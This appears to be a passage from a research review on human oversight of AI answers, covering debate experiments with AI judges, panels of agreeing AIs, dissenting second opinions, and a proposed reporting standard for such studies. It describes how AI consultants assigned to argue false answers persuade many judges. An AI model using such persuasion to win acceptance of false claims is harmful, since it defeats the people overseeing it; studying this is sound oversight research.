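The same study shows how an average can hide opposite effects. The researchers told AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate barely changed overall accuracy (52% to 51%). But accuracy rose from 91% to 93% for judges with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% for those with the false one.

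### Several AI systems that agree

A person who doubts one AI's answer can ask another. If three AIs are each right on 70% of cases and make independent mistakes, they will all agree on 37% of cases and be right on 93% of those. A participant who is also right 70% of the time and disagrees with all three should put the chance that the AIs are right at 84%. But if the three always make the same mistakes, they amount to one adviser and the chance is only 50%, and the participant can't tell from three matching answers which situation they are in.

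Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs on predicting incomes, reoffending and second dates. Each AI was right on 70% of cases, and participants' initial judgments were right on 64%. The AIs were decision trees trained on the same data and chosen so that their predictions varied. Participants' final answers were more accurate with three AIs than with one on incomes (74% against 71%) and dating (68% against 64%). This is unsurprising, because a majority of three partly independent advisers is more accurate than any one of them. Five AIs did not improve accuracy further.

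With three AIs, participants who initially disagreed with the majority switched far more often when the panel was unanimous.

| Task | Switched to a correct majority: unanimous / split | Switched to a wrong majority: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 79% / 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 58% / 25% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 68% / 35% |

Following a unanimous panel more often is reasonable if unanimous panels are usually right, as they were here. But participants were no better at recognising when a unanimous panel was wrong. In two of the three tasks, unanimity increased switching to wrong answers more than switching to right ones. Participants also felt more confident after a unanimous panel and less confident after a split one.

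The experiment did not assign unanimity at random, so the unanimous cases may have differed from the split ones in other ways. Each participant also saw few unanimous mistakes, which makes those switch rates imprecise. Because the experiment did not vary how independent the AIs were, it cannot show whether people would trust a unanimous panel less if its members shared most of their mistakes, as different chatbots may.

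Adding a dissenting voice can make people reject correct advice as well as mistakes. In the five-AI panels, one dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating, but it also made people less willing to accept correct advice on reoffending. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found a similar trade-off when people judged whether film reviews were positive. People who always saw a second opinion, supposedly from a person or another AI, accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. Their overall accuracy did not detectably change. People who saw a second opinion only when they asked for one sometimes avoided the increase in rejected correct answers.

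### A standard for reporting these experiments

Researchers who test whether people can judge AI answers should record each judge's answer and confidence before showing any advice. They should ask about the exact claim being tested, because the sceptics in Rahman and colleagues' study were usually right about individual claims. Recording a general belief is also useful for identifying people who are likely to be wrong in the same direction on many related questions.

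Researchers should report, at each level of confidence, how many judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing the AI's advice, and how many switched from the right answer to a wrong one. A comparison group should reconsider its answers without advice, to show how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

Researchers should also report how often the AI was right and how often it agreed with the judge's initial answer. If two systems differ in both respects, researchers should hold the agreement rate constant or at least adjust for it. For panels, they should report how often the members make the same mistakes and how accurate the panel is when it is unanimous.

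Some of the AI's answers should be false and match what the judge already believes, because a test in which every answer contradicts the judge cannot show whether people accept mistakes they agree with. Researchers can create such answers by assigning the AI a side regardless of the judge's view, as Rahman and colleagues did. They should report the results separately from those for false answers the judge initially rejected, which test whether people can resist bad arguments rather than whether they can find their own mistakes.

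### Cost and missing answers

Separating the results for judges who began right from those who began wrong requires much larger experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in corrections from 45% to 55%, researchers would need about 390 sessions with mistaken judges in each condition. If 38% of judges begin wrong, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, that means about 1,000 sessions per condition, or almost 190 hours of judges' time at 11 minutes per session. Researchers running smaller studies can still publish their counts so that others can pool them.

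Asking participants for their own answer before they see the AI's advice may change how they treat it, so researchers could ask only a random half and check whether final answers differ between the two groups. The initial "belief" recorded for someone who had no opinion may be a guess, which is another reason to record confidence.

Giving participants false answers that agree with them raises an ethical problem, because most will keep their mistaken belief and may become surer of it. Researchers can tell them the truth afterwards, but on medical subjects they should probably avoid false claims that a participant might act on before being corrected.

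The most serious objection is that the standard needs an answer key, and oversight matters most on questions where nobody has one. Researchers usually get around this by choosing questions that experts can answer and the judges cannot. Even then the key can be doubtful, as when Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false claims from published sources and had no experts verify them. A method that helps laypeople with questions experts have settled may also fail on questions that experts cannot answer either.

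Researchers can apply one part of the standard without an answer key. They can take a question with two incompatible answers and have the same AI defend one answer to some judges and the other to the rest. Suppose 84% of the judges who hear the first answer defended accept it, and 63% of those who hear the second accept that one. These are the rates at which Rahman and colleagues' judges sided with a consultant that was right and with one that was wrong. At least one of the answers must be false, so at least 63% of one group has accepted a falsehood, though nobody can yet say which group.
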